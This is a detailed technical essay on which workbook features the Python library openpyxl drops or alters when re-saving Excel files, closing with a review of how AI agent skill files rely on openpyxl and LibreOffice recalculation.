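Two options in the line that loads `budget.xlsm` control whether openpyxl keeps its macro and external link. By default, `keep_vba` is off and `keep_links` is on, so the macro is dropped and the link is kept. The programmer has to know this before loading the file, because changing the options afterwards has no effect on the workbook in memory. If the script then saves over the original, the macro is lost unless someone has a backup.

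The accompanying table covers four combinations for the change in C7. The script leaves `data_only` off in all four, which preserves the formulas.

| Load settings and name of the saved file | Macro for the monthly printout | Named range `TravelCap` | Link to `rates.xlsx` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, saved as `budget.xlsm` | Dropped, and Excel won't open the file | Kept in the file | Kept in the file, possibly damaged |
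| Defaults, saved as `budget.xlsx` | Dropped | Kept | Kept if the link has a single address; otherwise Excel may have to repair it |
| `keep_vba=True`, saved as `budget.xlsm` | Kept | Kept | Same as in the row above |
| `keep_vba=True, keep_links=False`, saved as `budget.xlsm` | Kept | Kept | Dropped; formulas still contain `[1]` |

The options in the third row are the careful choice for this workbook. But if a recent version of Excel has stored two addresses for `rates.xlsx`, no combination of these options will keep both. To keep both, a programmer would have to apply nicoamaro's fix or edit the file without openpyxl.

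## From 2017: charts, images and pivot tables are read and written again

Until 2017, openpyxl could create charts but couldn't read them, so loading and saving a workbook deleted every chart in it. In *Existing charts in excel document get whiped out*, Agent Smith posted a script that only loads `in.xlsx` and saves it as `out.xlsx`. The new file contained everything except the charts.

The version 2.4 edition of openpyxl's *Charts* documentation warns near the top that "Charts in existing workbooks will be lost." The *Simple usage* page has a similar warning about images and charts, but only for files "opened and saved with the same name". That condition is misleading, because saving under a new name protects only the original file. When Agent Smith used a new name, the charts were still missing from the saved file.

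In *Pivot table changed to plain text after saving file*, Vartanian reports that loading and saving a file turned its pivot table into plain text. Vartanian had wanted to update the data on one sheet so that the pivot table on another could use the new figures.

### Dates and warnings

According to openpyxl's change log, support for existing objects arrived over several years:

| Version | Date | Change |
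|---|---|---|
| 2.5.0-a1 | May 2017 | Reads and writes pivot tables |
| 2.5.0-a2 | June 2017 | Reads charts |
| 2.5.0 | January 2018 | First regular release with both |
| 2.5.5 | August 2018 | Reads images |
| 2.6-a1 | November 2018 | Reads chart sheets |
| 3.0.4 | June 2020 | Reads bubble charts |
| 3.1.0 | January 2023 | Keeps the border and fill around a chart |

The versions ending in a1 and a2 were early test releases, so most users probably got chart and pivot table support in January 2018.

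The warning that existing images and charts would disappear stayed in the documentation for version 2.5 after the problem ended. People also repeated it elsewhere, for example in a Python Forum thread where someone asked whether missing images were expected behaviour.

The current openpyxl tutorial warns only that shapes will be lost when a workbook is re-saved. A programmer who remembers the older warning, which included charts, may avoid openpyxl unnecessarily, or delete and rebuild charts that would have survived. But the current warning can make people too confident, because a chart that survives may still have changed.

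### How a chart gets through a round trip

openpyxl doesn't copy a chart's part from the old archive. It reads the chart and writes a new one:

1. It follows the sheet's relationships to the drawing part, which gives the position and size of each chart.
2. It parses the XML of the drawing and the charts into Python objects.
3. It copies a fixed list of settings, such as the title and legend, to the chart object that belongs to the sheet.
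4. On saving, it generates a new drawing part and new chart parts from these objects.

openpyxl can lose settings as soon as it parses a file. Its source code has a Python class for each XML element it supports, and the class defines which child elements an object can hold. The parser skips any other child without a message. Extension lists also lose data, because the openpyxl class for an extension keeps only the identifier and drops the contents.

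Excel charts also use extension lists. Microsoft's *2.2.1 Charts* describes one in each data series that can hold a separate fill for inverted values. If a chart of budget overruns uses that fill to show negative amounts in red, those bars may change colour after saving.

The list of settings in step 3 is also incomplete. The current openpyxl chart reader copies the title, the legend, the layout, the treatment of blank cells and the border and fill around the chart, among other things. It doesn't copy the chart's style number, its rounded corners or the viewing angle of a 3D chart, although openpyxl's chart-writing code can store all three. That code also creates a new plot area (the rectangle behind the bars or lines) and takes only the layout from the old one, so any background colour in the plot area is lost.

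Charts also lose their names. When openpyxl writes the drawing, it makes a new frame for each chart and names the frames Chart 1, Chart 2 and so on. If the printout macro in `budget.xlsm` looked for a chart named SpendingChart, it would fail after the save, even though the file still contains both the macro and the chart. The new frames also lack any alternative text the originals had for screen readers.

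Excel may store a chart's colours and style in two extra parts, `colors1.xml` and `style1.xml`, which appear in *Excel .xlsx errors*, a bug report about a file-cleaning program. openpyxl's chart object can't store either part, so both probably disappear when it re-saves the workbook. Losing them wouldn't necessarily change how the chart looks, because the chart part also contains formatting.

Users have reported several changes to charts. According to openpyxl's change log, version 2.6.2 (March 2019) fixed one bug that changed chart colours after saving and another that removed a chart's link to its pivot table. Until version 3.1.0, openpyxl also dropped the border and fill around every chart it loaded, because the reader in version 3.0 had no code to copy them.

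Pinnow, in *Title of existing charts get broken*, wrote the number 1 into one cell on the first sheet of a workbook. After the workbook was saved, the chart on the second sheet had no title. CM (2021), in *openyxl reading existing file*, simply loaded and saved a workbook with four filled cells and a column chart, and the chart was no longer visible. Clark replied that this was unusual if openpyxl hadn't raised an exception.

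Automated tests can easily miss such changes. In openpyxl 3.1.2, the test for reading charts loads a drawing from a sample file and checks that the result contains six charts. The test would fail if a chart were missing, but not if a chart had lost its title.

### Charts that openpyxl cannot read

openpyxl's chart code from 2019 lists sixteen chart types, including bar, line, pie, scatter, radar and stock charts. Waterfall, treemap, sunburst and funnel charts are not on the list. Excel stores these in a newer format called chartex, which needs separate code. For example, baseballyama's *API reference*, the documentation for a TypeScript spreadsheet library, has one kind of object for "legacy" charts and another for chartex. openpyxl's chart reader has no code for chartex, so it probably drops these charts, and its source code contains no warning for this case.

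A chart type on the list can still cause trouble. Bubble charts were on it in 2019, but openpyxl couldn't read them properly until the following year. In *Excel file with bubble chart*, Heitzig reduced a complex template to one sheet of data and one with a bubble chart. After a script opened and saved the file, Excel found unreadable content, and its repair removed the chart.

Sometimes a chart stops openpyxl from loading a workbook. Schoenfeld, in *Unable to load workbook with charts*, got a chart axis error just from loading the file, which openpyxl lists as fixed in version 3.1.0. Thénault (2022), in *crash on reading complex xl file*, had a similar crash when pandas opened a workbook with about a dozen sheets. Clark answered that openpyxl had no fine-grained way to ignore charts, although read-only mode doesn't load them. That helps someone who only needs the data, but a script can't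 save a workbook it has opened in read-only mode.

At least a failed load can't damage the workbook, because openpyxl hasn't written anything at that point.

If the openpyxl 3.0 loader hits a type error while parsing a sheet's drawing part, it prints the warning "Shapes and drawings will be lost" and loads none of that sheet's charts or images. Someone who reads that message in a script's output wouldn't expect to lose an ordinary bar chart as well.

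A single shape can make openpyxl lose a file's images. In *DrawingML objects*, a thread on openpyxl's mailing list, a user's file lost both its images and a drawn shape. Excel had described the edges of a rectangle inside the shape with the letters l, t, r and b, but openpyxl accepted only whole numbers there. The images survived once the user removed the shape, which openpyxl wouldn't have saved anyway.

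Other faults appear only when someone opens the saved file. In *We found a problem with some content in copy.xlsx*, Ryan used versions 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 to load and save a workbook without editing it. Excel reported a problem with the copy, and the repair log listed a drawing among the removed parts.

### Images, shapes and form controls

openpyxl needs Pillow, a separate Python library, to handle images. If Pillow isn't installed, the version 3.0 loader drops every image without a warning. An agent working in a new Python environment could remove a company's logo from a report this way, without any record of it in its log.

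With Pillow installed, openpyxl drops images it can't read and images in WMF, an old Windows format, but it prints a warning for each. It also ignores pictures that the workbook links to but doesn't contain. When it loads an image, it reuses the existing picture frame and updates only the reference to the image file. The image can therefore keep its name and description, even though a chart on the same sheet loses both.

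Excel also lets users place a picture inside a cell. In openpyxl's *How do I get images of an embedded cell?*, a user tried to read such a picture from cell K3 and got an empty list. Openpyxl never loads the picture as an image, so it is unlikely to write the picture back when it saves the workbook.

openpyxl still loses shapes because, although its drawing code has classes for them, it goes through only the charts and images when it saves. The warning about shapes appears only when the drawing fails to parse, so a shape that openpyxl reads without difficulty vanishes without a message.

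The loss can include a lot of text, because text in a shape is not also stored in the cells. openpyxl's *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving* describes a user who had put much of a workbook's text into shapes and lost all the text in them.

Form controls, such as buttons and tick boxes, can be lost even with `keep_vba` on, because openpyxl still rebuilds the sheet and drawing they belong to. A workbook can therefore keep a macro but lose the button that starts it. Slicers and sparklines are also lost, because openpyxl discards the extension lists they depend on.

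A script can lose more by copying a sheet within the workbook. According to the tutorial, `copy_worksheet` copies cells and certain sheet settings but not images or charts. If an agent duplicates a sheet named Budget to start next year's budget, the duplicate won't include the original's chart.

### Pivot tables and their caches

When openpyxl loads a workbook, its workbook parser reads the pivot caches. openpyxl then connects each pivot table to its cache, which several pivot tables can share. When it saves the workbook, it writes the pivot tables and caches back from the objects in memory without recalculating them.

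According to openpyxl's *Pivot Tables*, scripts aren't meant to create pivot tables because the specification, though extensive, "is not very clear". In a comment on the Stack Overflow question *create pivot table using openpyxl*, the user SpaceDog quoted the project's issue tracker: pivot tables "are very complicated and support was mainly added to preserve them". Preserving one is easier because Excel has already worked out the fields, cache and totals.

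Scripts can still change some settings of an existing pivot table, such as its source range. The documentation also shows how to make Excel refresh the table when it opens the file:

`ws._pivots[0].cache.refreshOnLoad = True`

This matters after an edit to the source data because the cache and the displayed totals still contain the old figures. The setting belongs to the cache, so each cache needs one line, which covers all the pivot tables that share it.

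The refresh setting has also caused problems. In *File with multiple pivots in a sheet needs recovery*, Oakden used version 3.0.2 on a workbook with two pivot tables on one sheet and their data on another. After the script inserted data and set the pivot tables to refresh, Excel offered to repair the file. In *update simply xls table destroy pivot on three sheets*, pka69 updated a source table and saved the workbook. Excel then found errors and destroyed the pivot tables on three other sheets.

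A pivot table can also survive a save but show wrong values. In openpyxl's *Pivot fields calculated as a % of parent row total get broken*, a user's template had a pivot field that showed each amount as a percentage of its parent row's total. After saving, the field was set to "No Calculation" and Excel showed the raw amount in percentage format, so a travel budget of 45,000 would appear as 4500000%. Excel added this calculation after 2007 and stores the setting in an extension list, which probably explains why openpyxl loses it.

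openpyxl 3.0.6 (January 2021) fixed an error in opening some pivot tables. Version 3.1.0 stopped conditional formatting from disappearing when a pivot table was updated.

A pivot table may still end up as ordinary cells, even though openpyxl has supported pivot tables since 2017. This always happened in versions before 2.5, and it can happen in newer versions when a script combines openpyxl with other tools. In *openpyxl update xslx sheet and preserve pivot table*, a user with version 2.6.2 loaded a workbook with openpyxl, set the pivot table to refresh and then used pandas' `ExcelWriter` on the same file. The pivot table became plain text, probably because of pandas' default write mode.

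### A pivot chart in a macro file

A pivot chart takes its data from a pivot table and can have buttons for filtering it. To preserve a pivot chart, openpyxl has to write the chart, the pivot table and the link between them. Early versions couldn't read pivot charts, but version 2.5.0-b1 fixed this in October 2017. The current reader copies the link and its associated formats.

Pivot charts could still change on saving, as Ignacio C reported in *Pivot chart get modified after saving XLSM file*. Ignacio C loaded an .xlsm file in version 3.0.3 with `keep_vba` on and saved it. The chart lost the buttons above and below its vertical axis, the first label on its horizontal axis, and the first entry in what seems to have been the legend.

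Ignacio C converted the same workbook to .xlsx and loaded it without `keep_vba`, and the chart didn't show these changes. The macro option may therefore have caused them, but the second test also changed the file type, and the conversion may have rewritten the chart before openpyxl loaded it. Loading the .xlsm file with the option off would have distinguished between these explanations, at least for the chart.

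Since the macros depend on `keep_vba`, it is safer to leave it on, then open a copy of the saved workbook in Excel and compare the pivot chart with the original. LibreOffice can also damage pivot charts, so it isn't a reliable substitute for Excel in this check.

### The chart and pivot table in the example workbook

Suppose a script loads `budget.xlsm` with openpyxl 3.1.5 and `keep_vba` on, raises the travel budget in C7 and saves the file.

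If the chart of spending by category is an ordinary bar chart, it should still be on the sheet, with the same position, size, title and legend. Excel can draw the longer travel bar from the changed cell. The chart will have a new name, though, and may lose a coloured plot area or rounded corners. If the owner had used a treemap instead, it would probably be gone.

The pivot table on Summary should also survive, but it will still show the total based on 40,000. The user might mistake this for damage, although Excel's pivot tables also keep their old totals after a manual edit until someone refreshes them. The script can set `refreshOnLoad` before saving so that Excel updates the table when it opens the file. A program that reads only the stored cells will still get the old total.

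If the finance department had put the rules for travel claims in a text box beside the budget, those rules would be missing from the re-saved file. The script would have changed the right cell and kept the chart, so an agent that checked only C7 and the number of charts would report success.

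## Since 2015: drop-down lists and conditional formats stored in extension lists

When openpyxl saves `budget.xlsm`, it drops the drop-down list of cost categories on the Budget sheet. It would have kept the list if someone had typed the choices directly into the data validation rule. A drop-down with typed choices looks the same on the sheet as one without, but Excel can store the two in different places, and openpyxl reads only one of those places.

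### Typed choices and choices on another sheet

Leah, in *Type of data validation being removed when saving excel file*, described a workbook whose drop-downs took their choices from a range on another sheet, `=lookups!$A2:A$5`. The drop-downs and their attached notes disappeared after a script edited and saved the file. When Leah instead typed the choices into the rule, separated by commas, the drop-down survived. The validation rules that openpyxl had loaded, which Leah printed, included the typed list but not the list from the other sheet, so openpyxl had missed it when loading the file.

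In the sheet's XML, a rule with typed choices sits in an ordinary `dataValidations` block, like the one in the standard's example at docx4java:

```xml
<dataValidations count="1">
  <dataValidation type="list" sqref="B2:B20">
    <formula1>"Travel,Meals,Software"</formula1>
  </dataValidation>
</dataValidations>
```

A rule that refers to another sheet can be stored in the extension list at the end of the same file. The next sketch is based on XML that Dfred (2018) posted while looking into a similar fault in PhpSpreadsheet, a PHP library, and leaves out the namespace declarations.

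```xml
<extLst>
  <ext uri="{CCE6A557-97BC-4B89-ADB6-D9C93CAAB3DF}">
    <x14:dataValidations count="1">
      <x14:dataValidation type="list">
        <x14:formula1><xm:f>Lists!$A$1:$A$3</xm:f></x14:formula1>
        <xm:sqref>B2:B20</xm:sqref>
      </x14:dataValidation>
    </x14:dataValidations>
  </ext>
</extLst>
```

Both rules cover cells B2 to B20, and both offer a list. Only the source of the list differs.

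The split goes back to Excel 2010. In *Learn Excel*, Jelen was surprised that a drop-down in that version could point to another sheet, and remembered earlier versions not allowing it. Excel 2007 can't use rules stored the new way. In *Data Validation settings disappear*, Joe reported that colleagues who opened an Excel 2010 workbook in Excel 2007 lost every rule that referred to another sheet. Joe added that the same ranges worked when typed directly into Excel 2007, which doesn't fit with Jelen's memory. It does fit with openpyxl's *Validating cells*, which gives an example of a drop-down that refers to a named sheet in an ordinary rule. The old location can therefore hold such a rule, even though newer versions of Excel often put it elsewhere.

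Other libraries have also missed validation rules stored in extension lists. A bug report for Apache POI, a Java library, describes a sheet with a different validation rule in each of four cells. The library returned every rule except the one that referred to another sheet. In a GitHub report about Microsoft's own Open XML SDK, a query for validation rules returned nothing for the same reason. A query that misses a rule doesn't delete it, but a program that relies on the result may treat the sheet as having no drop-downs.

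Typed lists can lose their choices too. Sypniewski (2023), in *Data Validation /commas and semicolons*, typed the list `1,1;1,2;1,3` in a version of Excel that uses decimal commas, and openpyxl loaded the rule without its choices. Excel had probably put the rule in an alternate content block, as Excel 2013 did in a LibreOffice bug report. Programs that read the file can also miss these blocks.

openpyxl can change even a rule that it does read. In *openpyxl messing up existing DataValidation in excel sheet*, Harris describes loading and saving a file in which the drop-down in C13 took its choices from row 6. After the save, it took them from row 5. openpyxl had also extended rules shared by two separate cells in a column, such as C15 and C28, to all the cells between them. Its change log lists a fix in October 2017 for validation ranges that merged in this way.

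### Conditional formats

Conditional formats have the same problem. In openpyxl's *BUG*, a user of version 3.0.10 had one rule that coloured cells equal to a given value and another that coloured cells whose text started with certain characters. When the user loaded and saved the workbook, openpyxl kept the first rule but removed the second with a warning.

openpyxl's *Conditional Formatting* shows how to create an ordinary rule for cells that contain a particular word, with the word stored as fixed text in the rule. For a "begins with" rule in the extension list, PhpSpreadsheet's later code, which Scrutinizer displays, takes the text from a formula instead. Excel probably uses the extension when the user picks a cell that holds the text, because the ordinary rule has no place for a cell reference there. If so, when openpyxl re-saves a workbook, it could keep a "begins with" rule whose text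 was typed in but lose one that refers to a cell.

Excel can store one data bar's settings partly in the original format and partly in an extension list. openpyxl began to partially preserve data bars in June 2015, according to its change log. It handles only the settings defined in the original standard. Borders and directions came in a later extension, so a data bar with a border stays on the sheet but loses the border.

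### From the extension list to the warning

The 2017 source code of openpyxl's sheet loader shows how a rule gets lost:

1. The loader goes through the sheet's XML and compares each tag with the tags for which it has code.
2. It turns an ordinary `dataValidations` or `conditionalFormatting` block into objects and attaches them to the sheet.
3. At an `extLst` block, it takes the identifier of each entry and looks up a name for it in a short table.
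4. It prints that name with the words "extension is not supported and will be removed". It creates no object for the entry's contents.
5. On saving, openpyxl generates the sheet from the objects attached to it. None of them holds the extension, so the new file doesn't contain it.

openpyxl can thus identify an entry as data validation and still have no code to keep it.

The warning dates from version 2.3.0-b2, released on 4 September 2015. The change log entry is "Warn that unsupported extensions will be dropped", so the release added a message about the loss but did not prevent it. By then, openpyxl handled ordinary validation rules better. In November 2015, Freyer (2015), in *Invalid Excel \*.xlsm file when editing a workbook containing an external sheet*, asked whether openpyxl could at least keep existing rules, and Clark answered that it now did.

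A more recent copy of the table, in openpyxl's code from 2024, has nine identifiers with eight different names. Besides conditional formatting and data validation, they cover sparklines, slicers, timelines (date filters for pivot tables), protected ranges, ignored errors and web extensions. Two of the identifiers, one for slicers and the one for timelines, contain a lower-case letter. The 2017 loader converts every identifier to capitals before looking it up, so it would not match either of these and would warn the user about an "Unknown" extension.

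The message also leaves out the sheet, the cells and the number of rules affected. By default, Python prints an identical warning from the same line of code only once per session, so a workbook that loses drop-downs on ten sheets can produce just one warning. The same conditional formatting warning can refer to the loss of a text rule or of a data bar's border.

The warning appears when openpyxl loads a file, but the file on disk stays intact until a script saves over it. *BUG* wrongly takes the warning to mean that openpyxl alters a file merely by reading it. St. Louis (2017), in *"Slicer list extension" warning message*, assumed the warning was harmless. St. Louis saw it while working on a sheet without slicers, wrote that "everything still works fine" and asked how to get rid of the message. A year later another user, Stephen, added that saving destroyed the slicers even though the script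 never touched their sheet.

### Rules lost from untouched sheets

Several users lost drop-downs from sheets that their scripts hadn't changed. Maurer's *List-Data-Validation lost from source file* included a small workbook and a script that only loaded and saved it. The drop-down was missing from the output. The drop-down lost from Maurer's real workbook was also on a sheet that the script hadn't changed, and Maurer asked why openpyxl rewrote such a sheet at all.

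openpyxl's *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation?* came from a user with a template written in Excel. The script worked on one sheet and the drop-downs were on another. Avoiding the extension wasn't an option, because the people who wrote the templates used Excel and Excel added it.

In another report on openpyxl's issue tracker, *Openpyxl loses data validations referencing lists of cells*, a user describes a public spreadsheet for real estate assets in 2021. Its drop-downs took their choices from a hidden sheet named Lists. The user made the sheet visible and saved the workbook again, but openpyxl still didn't find the drop-down rules. The user planned to recreate them by hand before saving the completed form.

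This loss matters most in forms and templates, whose owners use drop-downs so that everyone enters the same terms. A script that fills in a few cells removes the drop-downs for everyone who uses the file afterwards.

### Should openpyxl copy what it cannot read?

Users have proposed different ways for openpyxl to preserve content it doesn't read. The user with the Excel template wanted it to keep a sheet's extensions if the script hadn't touched the sheet. *BUG* proposed keeping every conditional format that a script hadn't modified. In *Too much information lost when saving workbook*, Helfer described updating a complex report and finding altered chart colours, missing axis labels and missing shapes. Helfer asked why openpyxl couldn't replace only the changed parts of the .xlsx archive and copy the others from the original.

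One of Clark's two main answers concerns the standard. In *UserWarning*, Steve B. (2020) asked why openpyxl removes conditional formats that work well. Clark replied that the extension isn't part of Office Open XML, "so openpyxl can't handle it", and called the warning a courtesy to users. Clark then clarified that openpyxl supports the formats in the specification and loses only some extended ones, and thought traffic lights were a popular example of those it loses. But openpyxl's documentation lists three sets of traffic-light icons as supported, so Clark may have had newer variants in mind.

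The other answer concerns time and money. In the slicer thread, Clark wrote in 2018 that supporting such extensions should be possible but wasn't a priority. Two years later, the answer was that nothing would change unless someone did the work or paid Clark to do it. Clark has also opposed options for choosing what openpyxl loads, arguing in Thénault's thread about charts that they would "clog up the interface".

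The point about the standard explains why openpyxl can't interpret the extensions, but not why it has to delete them. According to Microsoft's *2.2 Extensions*, the extensions follow conventions that the ISO standard provides. The ISO text in Microsoft's *Extension Class* also requires a program to preserve extensions for which it has no code. A program can copy a block of XML without interpreting it. Lack of time is a better reason, since volunteers maintain the library. The work is feasible but can take years, as it did for PhpSpreadsheet. In 2021, otargetj2s (2021) complained that users had reported the missing lists in early 2018 and that nobody had merged a fix. The library's later code does read conditional formats from extension lists.

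There is also the technical objection, which Clark didn't raise in these threads, that copied XML can refer to something openpyxl has changed or renumbered. How serious this is depends on what gets copied.

If openpyxl copied a whole untouched sheet into the new archive, as Maurer's question implies, cells could show the wrong text or formatting. A text cell contains only a position in the shared strings table, and a cell's formatting is stored only as a style number. The loader replaces both with the actual text and formatting, and openpyxl builds new tables when it saves. In the copied sheet, position 12 might then stand for "Meals" instead of "Travel". Ordinary conditional formats also refer to their colours by number. To prevent these errors, openpyxl would have to preserve the old tables or renumber the copied sheet.

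Copying only the extensions is easier. The table shows what should happen if openpyxl copied them after a script changed only C7 in a workbook like `budget.xlsm`.

| Content of the extension | What it depends on | Result of an unchanged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-down with its list on another sheet | Cell addresses and a sheet name | Works |
| "Starting with" rule that takes its text from a cell | Cell addresses | Works |
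| Sparklines | Cell addresses | Works |
| Newer data bar settings | An identifier that links them to the basic rule | Works only if openpyxl also keeps the identifier, which it now discards |
| Slicers | Separate parts in the archive | Fails unless openpyxl also keeps those parts and the relationships to them |

Inserting a row or renaming the Lists sheet would make the copied drop-down wrong. But openpyxl doesn't adjust ordinary validation rules after such edits either, so this is a weak reason to treat extensions differently. To be safe, openpyxl could copy extensions only if the script hasn't inserted, deleted or renamed anything, and print the warning otherwise. The users have the stronger argument for copying drop-downs, text rules and sparklines. Slicers need much more work, which Clark is understandably reluctant to do unpaid.

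A wrong rule can be worse than a missing one. If a drop-down moves to the wrong cells, Excel will reject correct entries there without explaining why. Copying the rules is therefore risky after some kinds of edit, but not after a script changes one number.

openpyxl has not adopted any of these proposals. Version 3.1.5, still the current release in April 2026, belongs to the same 3.1 series whose code still has the table of extensions to warn about. In July 2022, Clark told Aneugene (2022), in *excel file broken after opening and saving*, that version 3.2 would handle drawings and images much better, but had no release date for it. Users keep asking about related losses. Carpenter (2024) wanted to know whether openpyxl had any plan to keep all of a sheet's links to other parts, because a workbook with an embedded Acrobat document lost critical information on saving.

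### The drop-down and data bars in the example workbook

Loading `budget.xlsm` should produce two warnings, one for data validation and one for conditional formatting. After the change to C7, the saved file still has the data bars, but without their borders or custom direction. The drop-down is gone, so someone can enter "Travle", and the pivot table will show it as a separate category after the next refresh.

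A script can put the drop-down back before saving:

```python
from openpyxl.worksheet.datavalidation import DataValidation

dv = DataValidation(type="list", formula1="Lists!$A$1:$A$3")
dv.add("B2:B20")
wb["Budget"].add_data_validation(dv)
```

The programmer has to find the two ranges, and any input prompt or error message that belonged to the rule, in Excel or in the original XML, because openpyxl never loaded them. openpyxl writes the new rule in the ordinary place, where it can read the rule again later, but Excel may move the rule back to the extension list when it next saves the workbook.

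The workbook's owner can keep the drop-down by giving the list a name in Excel, such as `CostCategories`, and using that name as the drop-down's source. The rule then contains no reference to another sheet, so Excel should store it outside the extension list, and openpyxl keeps both the rule and the name. There is no similar workaround for the data bars. openpyxl can't write their borders, so someone has to restore them in Excel.

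## 2023 to 2026: AI agents adopt the same libraries

Most of the people who reported openpyxl's losses had written the script themselves and knew which library they were using. Since 2023, chat assistants have been able to write and run the same kind of script for someone who has never heard of openpyxl and only asked for a new number in a cell.

### From Code Interpreter to skill files

OpenAI began testing Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT plug-in that runs Python code, in March 2023. Subscribers got a beta version that July, and OpenAI told them they could ask it to analyse data, create charts and edit files (Datanami, *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’*, 2023). ChatGPT ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Users could upload Excel files and have ChatGPT process them with the Python libraries already in the sandbox, according to an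 early note from Datasette, an open-source data project.

By 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for the sandbox where its Claude models run code, listed pandas and openpyxl among the installed libraries. The current version also lists XlsxWriter. The sandbox runs Linux, so it can't run the desktop version of Excel. It also has no internet access, so Claude can't install other libraries. The sandbox includes Pillow, and without it openpyxl would drop every image.

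In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced that Claude could edit Excel files in the company's web and desktop apps by writing and running code in the same kind of environment. The instructions Claude used for this became public a month later. In *simonw/claude-skills*, Willison (2025) describes how he asked Claude for a ZIP file of everything in its `/mnt/skills` folder and put the contents on GitHub. One of the four skills in the folder was for Excel.

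Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* then pointed users to the company's public repository. By late December, according to Willison, the format's homepage listed Cursor, VS Code and several other tools as adopters, and OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex. Enterprise DNA, which tracks the repository, counted 197,938 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) on 20 November 2026, about 12,000 more than on 31 October. The repository covers many tasks, so its star count is a poor guide to how many workbooks people edit with the Excel skill.

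Other companies and researchers wrote their own instructions and also chose openpyxl. Nous Research installs a skill called *Xlsx* by default with its Hermes agent, and the company's *excel-author* skill adapts two of Anthropic's finance skills. The skill file in *HybridCUA* summarizes the job as "Edit on disk with openpyxl, re-read to verify, stop."

*MindMemOS* (2026) and *EfficientSkill* both describe software that produces skill files by revising the instructions after failed tasks. The revised skill file in *MindMemOS* includes an instruction to use openpyxl. A skill file in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) describes the library as "structure-preserving". That description is fair for sheets, cells and formulas, but an agent could easily assume it also covers slicers and text boxes.

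These documents show which libraries companies and researchers give their agents, but not what share of edits the agents make with each one. Willison reports that ChatGPT has also been able to install extra packages in its sandbox since January 2026, which gives it more libraries to choose from.

### The script in Anthropic's skill file

An early version of Anthropic's *xlsx skill* contains a sample script for editing an existing workbook. Without its comments and the lines that deal with other sheets and columns, it looks like this:

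```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

wb = load_workbook('existing.xlsx')
sheet = wb.active
sheet['A1'] = 'New Value'
sheet.insert_rows(2)
wb.save('modified.xlsx')
```

The script saves under a new name, so the original file survives. The new file still has the usual losses from loading and re-saving a workbook, and the skill file's instruction to match a template's existing format exactly doesn't prevent them.

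The skill applies to both .xlsx and .xlsm files. But its sample script leaves `keep_vba` off, so an agent that copied the script for `budget.xlsm` would drop the macro.

The line that inserts a row is also risky, because openpyxl moves the cells down without updating the references in formulas. Nous Research's *Xlsx* lists this among its pitfalls, but Anthropic's sample has no warning about it. If the budget's total in C11 adds up C2 to C10, it moves to C12 after the script inserts a row but still adds up the same range, so it misses the last budget line, which is now in C11.

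### What the two versions warn about

Anthropic has since rewritten the file. Two directories of agent tools, MCP Servers and Smithery, reproduce the 2026 text. It no longer includes the sample script, but has a short table that recommends openpyxl for edits and pandas for bulk data, and a list of openpyxl "gotchas".

| Possible loss | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, after saving a workbook loaded with `data_only` | Warning | Warning |
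| Cached results of formulas | Warning and a mandatory recalculation step | Same, with examples of programs that will read blanks |
| Macros in .xlsm files | No warning | Warning to use `keep_vba` |
| Links to other workbooks | No warning | Warning, and a script that refuses to continue |
| Correct references after inserting a row | No warning | No warning |
| Drop-downs and conditional formats in extension lists | No warning | No warning |
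| Text boxes, slicers and sparklines | No warning | No warning |
| Details of charts and pivot tables | No warning | No warning |

The 2026 version is an improvement for `budget.xlsm`, because an agent that follows it should keep the macro and be careful with the link to `rates.xlsx`. The agent would still lose the drop-down of cost categories. The new advice to find a workbook's input cells by their font colour or shading and write only there protects formulas from careless edits, but it doesn't change what openpyxl drops when it saves.

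The third-party skill at skills.sh is better on this point because it advises checking a workbook for features that openpyxl drops before editing it. But its claim that openpyxl keeps data validation is true only of ordinary rules, and its claim that openpyxl keeps images is true only if Pillow is installed. One of the commands it recommends, `uv run --with openpyxl script.py`, requests openpyxl but not Pillow. An agent that ran this command where Pillow wasn't already installed would probably drop a workbook's images without any message.

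Nous Research's *Xlsx* still warns that openpyxl removes charts, and it advises adding them again after an edit. Since version 2.5, however, openpyxl has read ordinary charts, so an agent that followed this advice could leave the workbook with two copies of the same chart.

These gaps may exist because people add warnings to skill files only after they notice a failure. *CUA-Gym* says that each item in its list of openpyxl lessons came from a specific debugging episode. A missing formula result causes a visible failure, so someone investigates it and adds a warning, but a missing drop-down on another sheet doesn't stop the script or change a number. If other skill files grew in the same way, the people writing them would have had little chance to learn about such losses. Systems that revise skill files automatically have the same weakness if, like *EfficientSkill*, they learn only from whether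 the cells contain the right values.

### Recalculation is a second round trip

Because openpyxl saves formulas without results, the edited budget would show no totals in a previewer or in pandas. Both versions of Anthropic's skill deal with this through a script, `recalc.py`, which the agent must run whenever the workbook contains formulas:

1. The agent saves the workbook with openpyxl. Formulas on every sheet lose their cached values, even on sheets the agent didn't edit.
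2. The script starts LibreOffice without a window. According to a March 2026 security audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub, published on skills.sh, it also writes a small macro into LibreOffice's settings folder.
3. LibreOffice loads the workbook into its own object model and calculates the formulas.
4. LibreOffice writes a new file over the one from openpyxl.
5. The script looks for errors such as `#REF!` and returns their number and locations to the agent.

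Step 4 adds a second round trip, through LibreOffice, which also fails to preserve some features. LibreOffice can damage a chart that openpyxl kept, and it can't restore a text box that openpyxl dropped.

Paul Thompson documented two such problems on LibreOffice's bug tracker, using Calc 24.2.1 and Excel 2021. In the first, Thompson opened an Excel workbook with a bar chart in Calc and saved it without changing anything. Excel then reported a problem with the file and repaired its drawings. In the second, a pivot table and the chart based on it both disappeared when Thompson opened the workbook in Calc.

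Another user examined Thompson's attachments and agreed that Calc had failed to import the pivot table and its chart, but wondered whether Calc supported pivot tables on a different sheet from their data. The example budget's pivot table is also on a different sheet from its data, though the budget's chart doesn't depend on the pivot table. Thompson's files show that a successful test of openpyxl alone isn't enough for an agent that also runs the recalculation step. But they are one user's files from 2024, so they can't show how often the import fails or whether it still fails in current versions.

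LibreOffice can also damage formulas. It has fewer functions than Excel, and the 2026 skill file warns that a function it can't evaluate becomes a `#NAME?` error in the delivered workbook. The skill file therefore tells agents never to use `XLOOKUP`, `FILTER`, `SORT` or a few other recent functions. Newer versions of LibreOffice can calculate these, but if openpyxl wrote the formula, only the first cell of a multi-cell result gets a value, and `recalc.py` still reports no errors.

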